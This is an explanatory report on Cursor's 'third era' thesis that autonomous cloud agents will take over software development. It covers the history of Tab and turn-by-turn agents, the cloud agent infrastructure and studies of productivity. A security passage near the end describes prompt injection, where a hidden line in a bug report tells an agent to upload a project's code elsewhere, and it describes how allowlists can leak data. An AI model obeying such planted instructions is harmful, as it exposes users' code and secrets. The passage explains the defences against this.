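# Cursor's "third era" thesis: the claim that autonomous cloud agents are taking over software development

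## The February 2026 post and its argument

"The third era of AI software development" is a blog post published in late February 2026 by Michael Truell, chief executive of Anysphere, the company behind the AI code editor Cursor. Truell divides programming with AI into three eras. In the first, a model predicted the programmer's next edit, and the programmer pressed Tab to accept it. In the second, programmers typed requests to an AI agent and corrected it as it worked. In the third, which Truell thinks has just begun, agents work alone for hours on their own computers in the cloud, then return changes for a person to check. He expects such agents to do the vast majority of development work within a year.

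gu-log's *Cursor's CEO Says It Out Loud* (2026), a blog commentary, dates the post to 25 February. The post is 660 words long, according to Plushcap's *The third era of AI software development*, an entry in a catalogue of company blogs. The table of contents on daily.dev, a reading site for programmers, shows three parts, which cover the move from Tab to agents, cloud agents and the evidence they return, and how Cursor's own staff work. Cursor's *La tercera era del desarrollo de software con IA*, the listing on the company's Spanish-language blog, summarizes the thesis in one sentence, saying that autonomous agents in the cloud are taking on larger tasks over longer periods.

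### Cursor and its owners

Four classmates at MIT (Truell, Sualeh Asif, Arvid Lunnemark and Aman Sanger) founded Anysphere in 2022, according to Contrary Research, which profiles start-ups. Truell told Anthropic that they began work on Cursor at the end of that year, betting that all software would eventually pass through AI models. They launched it in 2023 as a modified copy of VS Code, Microsoft's free code editor. An add-on would have been less work, but copying the whole editor let them design their own interface, as Cursor explained in a later product announcement. In December 2025, Fortune (2025) reported annualised revenue of $1 billion and a funding round that valued the company at $29.3 billion. Contrary Research put daily users that month at over a million.

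Anysphere is now a wholly owned subsidiary of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company. In April 2026, about eight weeks after the post, SpaceX agreed to help train Cursor's models. Under the terms reported in SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX partners with Cursor on AI training, floats potential $60B acquisition* (2026), SpaceX could either buy Cursor for $60 billion by the end of the year or pay $10 billion for the collaboration. WTOP (2026) reported in June, a week after the company's stock market debut, that SpaceX had chosen to buy. The deal took effect on 14 August, according to Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026). Cursor wanted SpaceX's computing power, and told its customers that the chips would let it build stronger models that cost less to run.

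Cursor offers its customers models from several companies, some of which sell rival coding tools. The sale upset one of these suppliers, OpenAI, which announced two weeks later that it would stop supplying its models. OpenAI set a cut-off of 12 November, extended it that day, and on 2 December announced a new agreement with SpaceX that keeps its models available (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*). SpaceX had renamed Cursor on 30 November, calling it Grok Build after its family of Grok models. Grok Build keeps Cursor's agent harness, the software around a model that supplies its prompts and tools and manages its runs (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*).

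Cursor brought SpaceX $608 million in revenue between the closing of the deal and the end of September, according to the company filing cited in *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. That is a pace of roughly $4.6 billion a year, more than four times the figure from the previous December. The total does not separate Tab from agents, or local agents from cloud agents, so it is evidence that Cursor is thriving but only weak evidence of how people use it.

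### One button, from request to merge

Truell assumes his readers know some terms that a small programming task can introduce. Suppose a web application has a button with a picture of a box on it, and users keep asking what the button does. The team decides to add a tooltip, a short label that appears when the mouse pointer rests on the button.

A developer who does this by hand opens the project in a code editor, a program for reading and changing the text files that make up the software. She finds the line that creates the button and adds the label. The editor can display her change as a diff, which marks each removed line with a minus sign and each added line with a plus sign:

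```diff
- <button id="archive">
+ <button id="archive" title="Archive this project">
```

This diff is two lines long, but the diff for a larger feature can run to hundreds. A colleague usually has to read those lines, because developers on a team do not normally put changes straight into the code they share. Instead, the developer opens a pull request, a proposal that others can inspect and comment on. This triggers continuous integration (CI), in which a server builds the application with the change and runs the team's automatic tests. One test might check that clicking the button still archives a project. If the tests pass and a reviewer approves, someone merges the pull request, and the tooltip becomes part of the shared code.

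An agent can take over the middle of this process. It is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, which let it read and edit files, run commands, look at the results and choose its next step. If an agent is told to add a tooltip to the archive button, it searches the project for the button, changes the line, starts the application to check that the label appears, and tries again if it does not. The result is still a diff in a pull request that has to pass CI and review.

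An agent that runs on a developer's laptop shares her files and processor, and it stops when she shuts the lid. A cloud agent runs on a remote server, in a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own files, programs and network access), so it keeps running when she is away.

Cursor's staff have demonstrated more or less this job. In Latent Space's *Cursor's Third Era*, a podcast interview with two people who work on cloud agents at the company, one of them, Jonas, shows a run in which he asked an agent to add a tooltip to a button. The agent worked for half an hour, including time spent starting the application and testing its change, then returned a pull request with a video of the tooltip appearing. Jonas could also take control of the virtual machine from his own screen and hover over the button himself. Cursor uses the term "artifact" for anything an agent returns as evidence along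 with its code, including videos, screenshots, logs and live previews. Half an hour is slow for a tooltip, but Jonas did not have to be there while the agent worked.

### The argument, step by step

Truell does not number his claims. Set out in order, they amount to five premises and a conclusion. For the middle steps, this report follows *"AI Programming Star" Cursor CEO* (2026), an account of the post by the financial news service Wallstreetcn.

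1. Users have moved from Tab to agents. In March 2025 Cursor had more Tab users than agent users, and by February 2026 agent users outnumbered Tab users two to one.
2. The developer's attention and the local machine hold turn-by-turn agents back. Such an agent (Truell calls it "synchronous") needs prompts and corrections while it works, and it competes for the resources of the developer's own computer, so one person can run only a few at a time.
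3. Cloud agents remove both limits. Each has its own virtual machine, and the developer can hand over a task and turn to something else while the agent writes, tests and revises, for hours if need be.
4. Artifacts make the results quick enough to review. With a recording or a live preview, a developer can judge the work of several agents without reconstructing what each of them was doing.
5. The change is already visible inside Cursor, where cloud agents create 35% of the pull requests that the company merges.

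From this Truell concludes that within a year agents of this kind will do the vast majority of development work.

The post's claims about attention, virtual machines and artifacts explain why developers would want to hand work to agents and what used to stop them. The usage figures are meant to show that developers are already doing so. Truell compares the result to a factory, writing that Cursor is now about "helping developers build the factory that creates their software". In this metaphor, developers build the factory, meaning the agents, their instructions and the checks on their work, and the factory produces the code.

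He also describes the people at Cursor who have gone furthest in this direction. Agents write nearly 100% of their code, while they break problems down, review artifacts and code, and give feedback. They now start several agents at once, where they used to guide a single one from start to finish. Such a developer might ask for the tooltip, a fix to the billing page and a new export format within ten minutes, then look at each as it comes back. It is hard to tell how much of the company works like this. About 65% of Cursor's merged pull requests still came from somewhere other than a cloud agent, so either the description fits only some of the staff or much of the "nearly 100%" was written by agents that developers were still steering.

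### The obstacles Truell concedes

Truell does not claim that the rest of the industry could switch tomorrow. He names two kinds of obstacle.

One problem is unreliable infrastructure. A flaky test sometimes fails even though nothing is wrong with the code, perhaps because it depends on the order in which two things finish loading. A broken environment is a computer setup in which the project will not build or run, for example because a required program is missing or is the wrong version. A lone developer easily works around both, but Truell argues that at industrial scale they interrupt agents run after run.

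Random test failures cause more trouble when agents run tests more often. Suppose a test fails at random in one run out of twenty. A developer who runs the tests four times a day sees the failure about once a week, recognises it and carries on. A team whose agents start a hundred runs a day sees it about five times a day, and each time the agent may mistake the failure for a fault in its own change and try to fix something that works. A broken environment is worse, because every run fails if every virtual machine starts from the same faulty setup.

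The other obstacle is that agents often lack the tools and context they need. A developer on the team has a password for the test database, can open the error logs, and knows that nobody changes the old payments folder before the end of the month. An agent on a fresh virtual machine has only what someone has given it. Cursor had begun working on this by the time of the post. Jonas told Latent Space that the company's earlier cloud agents typically ran on machines that nobody had set up for the project, so they could read and write code but had no good way to run it. Newer agents can set up a project themselves, and developers can store passwords and keys for them to use.

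These concessions matter more to the forecast than their place near the end of the post suggests. Cursor can improve its virtual machines by releasing an update, but the flaky tests and the undocumented knowledge about the payments folder are in its customers' codebases. gu-log similarly argues that the state of a team's tests and codebase keeps it out of the third era more than any lack of intelligence in the models does. If so, a forecast with a one-year deadline depends partly on thousands of companies doing maintenance they have put off, in some cases for a decade. Agents might do some of that maintenance, which would help Truell's case.

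### Observation, engineering and prediction

The premises are not all of one kind, and the evidence that would settle them differs accordingly.

The post makes two observations based on counts from Cursor's own records, one about the move from Tab to agents and the other about the share of pull requests inside Cursor that cloud agents create. The first covers Cursor's customers, but it counts users of agents in general, including people who steer every step. The second is specific to cloud agents, but it covers only the staff of the company that builds them. Neither figure shows cloud agents catching on among ordinary customers, which is what the post forecasts. InfoQ (2026), covering a later Cursor release, made a stronger claim than Truell did when it wrote that twice as many users were now running "autonomous agents" as were using Tab.

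The two premises about limits are engineering claims, and Truell is plainly right about the local machine. A virtual machine in a data centre doesn't use the resources of the developer's laptop, and a company can rent as many as it will pay for. His claim about attention is more doubtful. A cloud agent frees the developer from watching, but she still has to describe the task well at the start and judge the result at the end, and a misunderstanding she would have caught in the first minute of a turn-by-turn session can now go unnoticed until the work is finished. Samantha, the other Cursor employee on Latent Space, describes asking for a toggle switch and finding, after fetching and running the code, that the agent had built a checkbox. I would not say the limit has been removed, because the demand on attention has moved to the start and end of the job. It is probably smaller there, but how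 much smaller still needs to be measured.

Cursor's agents return videos and previews, as anyone with an account can confirm, but Truell offers no measurement to support his premise that these artifacts make review quick enough. His colleague Jonas is more guarded. He told Latent Space that a video is a much easier place to start than a giant diff, but does not replace reading the code. Truell's own list of habits has developers reviewing code as well as artifacts. The time a developer needs for a first look has surely fallen, but the time she needs before she can responsibly merge may not have fallen by nearly as much.

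Someone could accept all five premises and still predict that cloud agents will do a third of the world's development work in early 2027, rather than "the vast majority". Cursor's staff are unusual because they know the tool better than anyone and can fix it when it gets in their way. Truell's prediction also requires other companies to follow Cursor's path quickly. To support that speed, he argues that the eras are getting shorter. Tab's lasted nearly two years, and the era of turn-by-turn agents, he writes, "may not last one". He is comparing only two eras, and the length of the second is a forecast.

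Better models are the more persuasive reason to expect the shift to happen quickly. According to gu-log, Truell ties the recent surge in agent use to three releases: Anthropic's Opus 4.6, OpenAI's Codex 5.3 and Cursor's own Composer 1.5. Jonas likewise credits new models from Anthropic and OpenAI with a jump in how much an agent can work out alone. The new models may also explain a change in Truell's emphasis. In December 2025, Fortune reported that he presented Cursor as a tool for experts who want to get into the details of their code, which could also do a job from end to end when they wanted to step back. Two months later, his post described agents doing the job from end to end as the future of software development.

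Truell's post promoted a product he sells as Cursor's chief executive. It came out in the same week as a major release of Cursor's cloud agents, and Wallstreetcn reports that he called the new features an early but important step towards the third era. This doesn't make his figures false, but he chose which ones to publish and had little reason to include how many of the agents' pull requests reviewers rejected or how long the reviews took.

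Cursor acted on Truell's forecast. In April 2026 it released Cursor 3, with an interface built from scratch around agents, and the later version released under the Grok Build name went further. 凤凰网 reported that its rewritten agent window no longer depends on the internals of VS Code and can handle dozens or even hundreds of agents in parallel. This is decent evidence that Truell meant the forecast, since a company is unlikely to rebuild a product that already earns a billion dollars a year just to support its marketing. Both releases kept the old code editor for people who still wanted to write code themselves.

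## Tab autocomplete and turn-by-turn agents: the first two eras

Programmers who still type their own code in Cursor use Tab, its autocomplete, as they work. Tab descends from GitHub Copilot, an assistant that the code-hosting company GitHub released as a preview in June 2021. Copilot continued the text from where the programmer had stopped, so it could finish a line or write a whole function from its name. But it could only add text at that spot, and much of programming is changing existing code.

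Cursor's autocomplete began as an add-on for people who already had Copilot. Cursor's *Changelog* lists it as Copilot++, a "very experimental" feature that used the programmer's recent edits to suggest diffs near where she was typing. Cursor later renamed it Tab and added the ability to jump to the next edit. Asif, one of the founders, explained the idea in October 2024 in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Cursor Team*. He said that once a programmer has accepted an edit, it is often obvious that the next one belongs 18 lines further down, so pressing Tab should take her there and pressing it again should make the change. The team competed internally to see how many times in a row they could get someone to press Tab.

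### Predicting the next edit

Sanger told the podcast that Tab's goal was to eliminate "low entropy actions". In information theory, entropy measures how uncertain the next item in a sequence is. The entropy in bits is the sum of −p log₂ p over all possible next items, where p is each item's probability. It is zero when only one item is possible, and three bits when eight are equally likely.

Suppose the developer who added a tooltip to the archive button carries on down the page:

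```html
<button id="archive" title="Archive this project">
<button id="rename" title="Rename this project">
<button id="delete">
```

A programmer has finished two buttons and her cursor is on the third. She has already decided what to type, and almost any other programmer could predict it. If the autocomplete model gives "Delete this project" a 97% chance and a single alternative the other 3%, the entropy of its prediction is about 0.2 bits.

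Next she has to set how many days the application keeps a deleted project before erasing it, which could be 7, 14, 30, 60, 90, 180, 365 or 730. If all eight look equally likely, the entropy is three bits. A better model won't reduce it, because the answer depends on the company's lawyers or its storage bill and isn't in the code. This is roughly where Tab stops being useful, since it can save her typing once she has decided but can't make the decision for her.

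Tab also has to be fast, since a suggestion is worthless once the programmer has typed the line herself. A model called Fusion cut the server's response time from 475 to 260 milliseconds, according to joshuaberkowitz.us' *Cursor’s Fusion Tab Model*. Sanger described several techniques for achieving this kind of speed. Tab processes a lot of code and generates very little, which suits a "mixture of experts", a model that uses only some of its parts for each piece of text. The server also reuses its calculations for code that has not changed since the last keystroke instead of processing the whole prompt again. Because most of an edited passage is identical to the original, Cursor gives the model the old code as a draft. The model can check many words of the draft at once, which is faster than generating them, and only has to generate new text where the edit differs from the original.

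### Learning when to show nothing

A bad suggestion takes a moment to read and may break the programmer's concentration, so Tab also has to predict when to show nothing. Copilot used a separate filter for this, according to a 2022 analysis by the programmer Parth Thakkar. A small statistical model scored each situation on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed no suggestion if the score was below 15%.

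Cursor wanted the Tab model itself to learn this judgement. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained how the company did it with reinforcement learning, a method in which a model tries different actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat those that scored well. Say Cursor wants a suggestion to appear only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. It can set the reward at 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

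0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive exactly when p is above 25%. The tooltip for the delete button, at 97%, has an expected reward of 0.72. A guess at the number of days, with a one-in-eight chance of being right, has an expected reward of −0.125, so the model does better by showing nothing. Cursor's real reward is more complicated, and also takes account of the size of a suggestion and of jumps to other places in the code.

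To turn rewards into a better model, Jackson and colleagues used the policy gradient theorem. In its usual form it gives the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters θ in order to raise the average reward J:

∇J(θ) = E[ R(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s, θ) ]

Here s is the state of the code, a is the model's action, R is the reward, and π is the probability the model assigns to that action. Training with this formula makes each action more probable in proportion to its reward, or less probable if the reward is negative. The average, E, must be taken over the current model's actions, so every update makes the old data stale, and Cursor has to release the new version to users to collect more. One round took an hour and a half to two hours. Cursor had plenty of data because Tab handled over 400 million requests a day.

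The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and saw fewer unwanted ones. Cursor does not publish the underlying acceptance rate, but if it started at 30%, users would have accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions and rejected 700. With the new model, they would see 790, accept 303 and reject 487, which is 30% fewer rejections.

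GitHub originally aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate with Copilot, but realised that this could favour lots of short, simple suggestions, as it explained in *The road to better completions*. It now also measures how much of the accepted text stays in the code. Cursor's reward for size should guard against the same problem, but the two published percentages don't show whether it did, or whether the accepted code was correct.

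### The loop of a turn-by-turn agent

A turn-by-turn agent starts from an instruction, so it can do work that tab autocomplete couldn't predict from recent edits. For example, if users complain that they still get emails about projects they have archived, a developer can ask the agent to fix the problem.

1. The developer types a prompt: "Stop emailing people about archived projects."
2. The agent searches the project for words such as "email" and "notify", and opens the file that sends a daily summary.
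3. It edits the file so that the summary skips any project marked as archived.
4. It runs a command that starts the team's tests.
5. The tests fail, and the error message reports that projects have no field called `archived`.
6. The agent searches again, finds that the field is called `archived_at`, corrects its edit and reruns the tests, which pass.

The developer reads the diff and remembers that the application also sends instant alerts, from a different file. She types a second prompt, and the agent starts again. In steps 2 to 6, the agent works in a loop with its tools without help, while a second, slower loop relies on the developer to review the result and catch problems the tests could not.

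Cursor built the inner loop in stages. Cursor's *New Composer UI, Agent, Commit Messages* (2024) announced an early agent that could choose which files to read and use the terminal, the window where programmers type commands. An agent also needs feedback to tell when a step has gone wrong. Cursor reported that a later release let the agent see exit codes, the numbers programs return to signal success or failure, and read warnings from a linter, a tool that flags likely mistakes.

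Even step 3 was harder than it looks. Sanger said in the 2024 interview that the strongest models of the time planned changes well but made silly errors when writing them as diffs, such as miscounting lines in a large file. Cursor had the strong model sketch the change and trained a second model to apply the sketch to the file. He said that applying the sketch with ordinary text matching failed at least 40% of the time.

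### Why a developer can run only a few

If each agent works for four minutes between prompts, and the developer needs two minutes to read its result and reply, she can keep three agents going. By the time she has answered the third, the first has finished again, so a fourth would only lengthen the queue. The limit depends on the ratio of working time to answering time. If the agents worked for an hour and each result took ten minutes to check, she could manage seven. Both estimates are on the high side, because they allow her no time to remember what each agent was doing.

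Some of the interruptions are requests for permission. Cursor introduced "Yolo Mode" to let an agent run commands without asking, but this removes the developer's chance to stop a harmful command, such as one that deletes the wrong folder. Review is harder to skip. The programmer Simon Willison was sceptical of running several agents at once because even one produced code faster than he could check it. He later accepted it for some jobs, such as testing whether an idea would work, but wrote that he could still review and finish only one significant change at a time.

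The laptop's capacity also limits how many agents can work at once. Engineers at the payments company Block found that building an Android app normally took under three minutes, but took 15 when several agents started builds on one computer. Running four builds one after another would have been faster. The agents also mixed up their test results because the output from different builds was jumbled together. Giving each agent its own copy of the files stops them from overwriting one another's edits, but they still share the processor.

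In the description of their talk for Anthropic's *Giving coding agents their own computers* (2026), Cursor's Jonas Nelle and Alexi Robbins put the practical limit for local agents at one or two tasks at a time. They build the cloud alternative, so they have an interest in the claim, but the number is plausible for work that needs frequent answers from the user. Many of Cursor's customers do not run two agents at once. According to Cursor, 86.6% of its most engaged users had started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of users between the median and the 90th percentile for engagement.

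### When the eras began and ended

Truell gives the Tab era nearly two years. The release dates allow several other answers.

Copilot became generally available in June 2022. Cursor followed in March 2023, according to Contrary Research. The Copilot++ beta probably dates from November 2023, because the same release added OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which came out that month. Cursor presented its redesigned autocomplete on Product Hunt, a site for announcing new products, on 29 February 2024. The early agent arrived on 24 November 2024. Cursor made the agent its default mode on 19 February 2025, according to its *Agent is ready and UI refresh* (2025). In the passage that gu-log quotes, Truell says developers moved to agents later, slowly through the summer of 2025 and then rapidly over the following months.

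| Start of the Tab era | End of the Tab era | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot preview, June 2021 | Agent becomes Cursor's default, February 2025 | 3 years 8 months |
| Cursor launch, March 2023 | Agent becomes Cursor's default, February 2025 | 1 year 11 months |
| Copilot++ beta, about November 2023 | Habits begin to shift, summer 2025 | about 1 year 8 months |
| Redesigned autocomplete, February 2024 | Agent becomes Cursor's default, February 2025 | just under 1 year |

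"Nearly two years" is therefore a fair description of Cursor's own history but a poor one of software development as a whole, the subject of Truell's title. Programmers had been using Copilot for well over a year before Cursor existed.

His guess that the second era may not last a year depends more on the starting date. If the era began when the agent became the default, it was already a year old when he published the post. If it began when agent users overtook Tab users, it was younger, because Tab was still well ahead in March 2025. The second reading favors his guess and is probably the one he had in mind. Even so, Truell and Asif conceded in *Meet the new Cursor* in April 2026 that engineers were "still micromanaging individual agents", which describes the second era fairly well.

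The products overlapped more than the word "era" suggests. According to Cursor's *Simplified Pricing, Background Agent and Refreshed Inline Edit* (2025), the company released background agents, the forerunners of its cloud agents, on 10 May 2025, along with a new Tab model that could edit several files. This was less than three months after the turn-by-turn agent became the default. Cursor added the reinforcement-learning version of Tab four months after the May release. So by the middle of 2025 a customer could use the tools of all three eras in one program, and Cursor was still doing research on Tab, the oldest of them.

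Launch dates support Truell's claim that the pace is quickening. The early agent came almost nine months after the redesigned autocomplete, and background agents followed five and a half months later. But these intervals measure how quickly Cursor ships new features, and its customers may take much longer to change how they work.

### What the second era changed

Suproteem Sarkar, who teaches finance and applied AI at the University of Chicago, used the February 2025 switch to measure how agents affected output. Sarkar compared organisations that were already using Cursor when the agent became the default with organisations that were not using it. The first group went on to merge 39% more pull requests, according to Plushcap's summary of Cursor's post about the study.

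Sarkar also found that more experienced developers accepted the agent's code more often, with acceptance rising by 6% for each standard deviation of experience. LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025) reported that nearly two thirds of first messages to the agent asked it to write code. More experienced developers were more likely to ask for a plan or an explanation. Sarkar suggests that the work may be shifting from typing code to giving instructions. If so, experience still matters a lot in the second era, perhaps because experienced people make better requests and can tell sooner whether the agent has met them.

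State of AI's *Cursor Enterprise Case Studies*, a critique of the company's marketing, objects that the study behind the 39% figure relies on Cursor's own data and covers only 15 weeks after the switch. Some of the gain may also have come from a better model. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was stronger at coding, five days after the agent became the default, and Cursor's customers could use it immediately.

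He, Miller and colleagues (2025) found less favourable results over a longer period when they studied how adopting Cursor affected development speed and code quality in 807 open-source projects. The gain in speed lasted only two months, according to State of AI, while warnings from automatic code checks rose by 29.7% and code complexity by 40.7%, and both stayed up. Sarkar studied organisations that already had Cursor, while He and colleagues studied projects that were just starting with it, so this does not directly contradict Cursor's story, although State of AI says it does. But Sarkar's 15 weeks are too short to rule out the same slow build-up of messy code inside companies.

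The broadest comparison, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), covers all three kinds of tool. It uses data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to measure how many commits (saved sets of changes) they made after adopting each one. Autocomplete raised the number by 40%. Adding turn-by-turn agents brought the total gain to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. A developer who used to make 100 commits a month would therefore make 140, then 240, then 280. The second era brought by far the largest increase, 71% over autocomplete alone, while autonomous agents added another 17%.

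Commits rose 180%, but the number of projects rose only 50% and software releases 30%. MIT's Sloan business school attributes the smaller increases to the fact that people still have to review the changes and launch the product. Agents that run for hours without supervision will give those people more code to review, unless the agents can also do some of the checking.

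## Autonomous cloud agents: how they work and what sets them apart

On 24 February 2026, in the same week as Truell's post, Cursor gave its cloud agents a way to do some of this checking. The agents could now run the program they were changing, operate it on screen with a mouse and keyboard, and record a video of the result. In *Cursor agents can now control their own computers*, Nelle and Robbins called this the biggest shift in how Cursor builds software since the move from Tab to turn-by-turn agents.

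### From bug report to pull request

Jonas Nelle, who demonstrated the tooltip, also showed Latent Space how a cloud agent had fixed a bug on Cursor's own website, where users can attach images to a prompt. If someone attached five images and removed four before sending the prompt, the site still sent all five.

A developer who fixes such a bug by hand has to start the website, find the clicks that trigger the fault, and repeat them after every attempted repair. A cloud agent does much the same:

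1. The developer describes the bug and adds `/repro`, a command that tells the agent to reproduce the fault before fixing it. She can send the request from her editor, her phone, Slack or a comment on GitHub.
2. Cursor starts a virtual machine from a saved image, a copy of a disk that already holds the project and the programs it needs. The agent works on a separate branch, a line of changes that leaves the shared code alone.
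3. The agent opens the website in a browser on its machine, attaches five images, removes four and presses send. This starts a second Cursor agent inside the first one's machine, and all five images turn up in its prompt. The first agent makes a video of the failure.
4. It finds the faulty code and changes it.
5. It goes through the same clicks again and makes a second video, in which only one image arrives.
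6. It uploads the branch and opens a pull request with the videos attached.

The second video, of the working page, would prove little without the first, which shows the agent triggering the bug. Programmers who practise test-driven development take a similar precaution by writing a test and watching it fail before they write the code that makes it pass. Nelle said bugs like this used to take a long time to reproduce, and that a developer can now merge the fix in about 90 seconds. That figure covers only the developer's time, and he didn't say how often the fixes held.

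The model operates the screen by receiving a picture of it and returning the coordinates of the next click. A single test can involve dozens of pictures, so Cursor gives the job to a subagent, a second agent with its own instructions and conversation, which passes only a written summary back to the main agent. The subagent can use the whole desktop rather than just a browser, which was necessary here because choosing an image to upload opens a file window outside the web page.

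The same abilities help with code that has little to do with appearance. Nelle had asked for a better error message when someone tries to save a password or key that is too long. Without any instructions on how to test this, the agent opened the browser's developer tools, pasted in 5,000 copies of the letter A, and pressed save to see the new message. Nelle and Robbins describe an agent that spent 45 minutes testing the company's documentation site, and another that built a web page to demonstrate a security hole through which an attacker could read a user's clipboard. A third had to switch off a setting that hid an unfinished page to test its work, and switched it back on before opening the pull request. Cursor picked these examples for a product launch, so they show what the agents can do but are weak evidence of how often they do it.

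An agent can keep working after it opens a pull request. According to Cursor's *Capabilities*, a guide to its cloud agents, an agent can pause and resume when a reviewer comments or someone answers its question in Slack, for up to 180 days. If CI fails, the agent tries to fix its own change, and Cursor stops these automatic attempts after ten. Some limit is sensible because flaky tests can fail even when the code is correct.

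### Putting the computer away

A developer may not look at the result until the next day, and an idle virtual machine costs money. Cursor therefore needs to shut machines down without losing the agent's place. A disk snapshot preserves the files, so a new machine can start with everything installed. Hibernation also preserves the machine's memory, so a page the agent had open in its browser is still open when the machine wakes.

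Sometimes Cursor discards the machine. ZenML's *Building and Operating Agentic AI Coding Products at Scale with Temporal* (2026) summarises a talk by Jeremy Stribling, an engineer on Cursor's cloud agents. If a developer returns to an old conversation, Cursor can start a fresh machine, fetch the agent's branch and reload the conversation, so the agent appears to have been waiting all along.

Ma explains in *What we've learned building cloud agents* that this works because Cursor separates three parts of the system. A loop on Cursor's servers asks the model for its next step, a virtual machine carries out the step, and a separate store holds the conversation. When the agent fixing the image bug clicks "send", the loop passes the click to the machine and the store records it. If the machine fails, the loop can start another, and the developer can still read the conversation.

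### Surviving server failures

In Cursor's first design, one server ran an agent's loop from start to finish. These servers crashed often. They periodically saved their progress so another server could try to take over, but only about 90% of runs succeeded. Cursor then moved the loop to Temporal, a commercial system that records each completed step of a long job and lets any available server continue from the last completed step. If a server fails after the agent has fixed the image bug but before it has made the second video, its replacement can start on the video, and Cursor does not have to pay for the model to write the fix again.

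Ma puts reliability after the move at more than 99%. If a developer hands over ten tasks each morning and each has a 90% chance of running to the end, all ten will do so on about 35% of mornings (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). If each has a 99% chance, all ten will do so on about 90% of mornings.

That comparison may make the new system look better than it is, though, because ZenML gives the 90% as a success rate for agents and the 99% as one for "activities", Temporal's word for individual steps. If each step had a 99% chance of success, a 100-step run without retries would finish only 37% of the time. If Temporal tried each step up to three times and the failures were independent, a step would fail for good once in a million times, and a 100-step run about once in 10,000. But real failures tend to come together, since an outage at the model provider could make all three attempts fail, so Cursor's runs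 can't be that reliable. These figures also only measure whether the software ran without failing, so an agent that returns bad code without crashing counts as a success.

The move created a new problem with software updates. Temporal restores an interrupted job by running its code again against the record of what has already happened, and if Cursor has changed the code, the record may no longer match the new code. At first a single job lasted as long as the agent did, which exposed it to every update during that time. Cursor now starts a new job for each turn of the conversation and tests updates before release by replaying records of real jobs.

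### Commands that nobody approves

A local agent can ask permission before it runs a command. If a cloud agent did that, it might wait for hours before anyone noticed, so Cursor lets it run every command without asking. Ma adds that the company prompts cloud agents to be more independent than local ones.

Cursor's guide to its security settings, *Secrets & Network*, warns that this leaves agents open to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. For example, a report of the image bug might contain a line telling the agent to upload the project's code to another website. The developer could refuse the command if she were at her desk, but she may not see it until the next morning.

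One of Cursor's defences hides passwords and keys from the model. The website may need a password to reach its test database, so Cursor makes the password available to programs on the machine. Wherever it would appear in the agent's conversation or code, Cursor replaces it with a placeholder. The agent can still use a password it can't see, so a malicious command could send it to an outside server. Hiding passwords therefore protects them much better when network access is also limited.

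Customers can let agents reach any website, only Cursor's standard list plus their own additions, or only the sites they name. Cursor's own services and the code host stay reachable in every case. Agents have internet access by default, so a customer who wants to restrict it must do so herself, and she can easily allow too much. For example, agents upload their videos to one Amazon storage address, and a customer who allows every address with the same ending would also let an agent send her code to any other Amazon customer's storage in that region, including an attacker's.

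Anthropic, by contrast, has no dedicated store for secrets in its cloud coding sessions, so it tells users not to add keys to the environment settings.

### When a bad computer looks like a bad model

A developer who has worked on a project for a year has everything it needs on her laptop, including programs she has forgotten installing. Cursor had to reproduce this setup for its own agents. *How we set up our cloud agent environment*, by Hogan and Saripalli, describes how the company first rewrote its setup scripts, because most of its engineers use Macs and the virtual machines run Linux. The agents were still bad at running the code. Starting the product took a long series of commands and options that the engineers knew by heart, and writing them down for the agents helped only a little, because the commands were easy to get wrong.

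Cursor then built `anydev`, a single tool that starts any of its services, documents its own options, and restarts long-running processes when they fail. Hogan and Saripalli say this is when cloud agents began to add real value over local ones. But a simpler way to start the product would also have helped an agent on a laptop, and probably the engineers.

An ordinary program stops with an error message if something it needs is missing. An agent reads the message and tries something else, which makes it useful but also hides the fault. For example, the agent that had to stop emails about archived projects needed a failed test to correct the name of a field. If the test database hadn't started on its virtual machine, the tests couldn't have run. The agent would have reread its change, found it plausible and opened a pull request with the wrong name still in it. The run would have ended normally,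 and the developer would have blamed the model for careless code when the fault began with the database.

Ma writes that Cursor repeatedly traced small declines in quality to faults of this kind. These faults mattered less a year earlier, when the models could not make much use of a working computer. The instruction to be independent discourages agents from stopping for help, so they may be more likely to continue without the database, which would make the faults harder to spot.

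Cursor uses another agent, Cloud Doctor, to check its cloud machines regularly for failures. Cloud Doctor separates temporary glitches from real faults, looks for the cause, and can open a pull request with a fix. It also reads the records of other agents' runs to find instructions that misled them or approaches that took too long. Hogan and Saripalli do not report how many faults it misses or how many of its fixes are wrong.

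An agent can set up a customer's environment, and Cursor saves the result once the code runs. Keeping it up to date is harder. Whitmore, Wetterau and Bradford, who work on the product, wrote that customers' environments are fixed at one point in time and need rebuilding when they no longer match the code. A reply in a Cursor forum thread called *Terrible cloud agent experience* acknowledged that changing the setup does not always make Cursor discard the old saved machine. The agent then starts on a computer that no longer matches its instructions, and the only sign may be worse code.

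Truell concedes that there are infrastructure problems, and Nelle gave Latent Space some detail about them. Nelle said that small teams with simple projects adopted cloud agents first, and that projects with slow, complex builds would have to wait longer for proper support.

### What would make this a separate era

Truell's third era combines five properties. The agent runs on a remote machine, its user is absent, the job lasts a long time, the agent tests its own work, and many agents run in parallel. Cursor sells them together, but they can come apart:

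| Case | Remote machine | User absent | Long job | Tests its own work | Many in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud agent fixes the image bug from one prompt | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes |
| Agent works on a laptop overnight | No | Yes | Yes | If the project runs there | Only a few |
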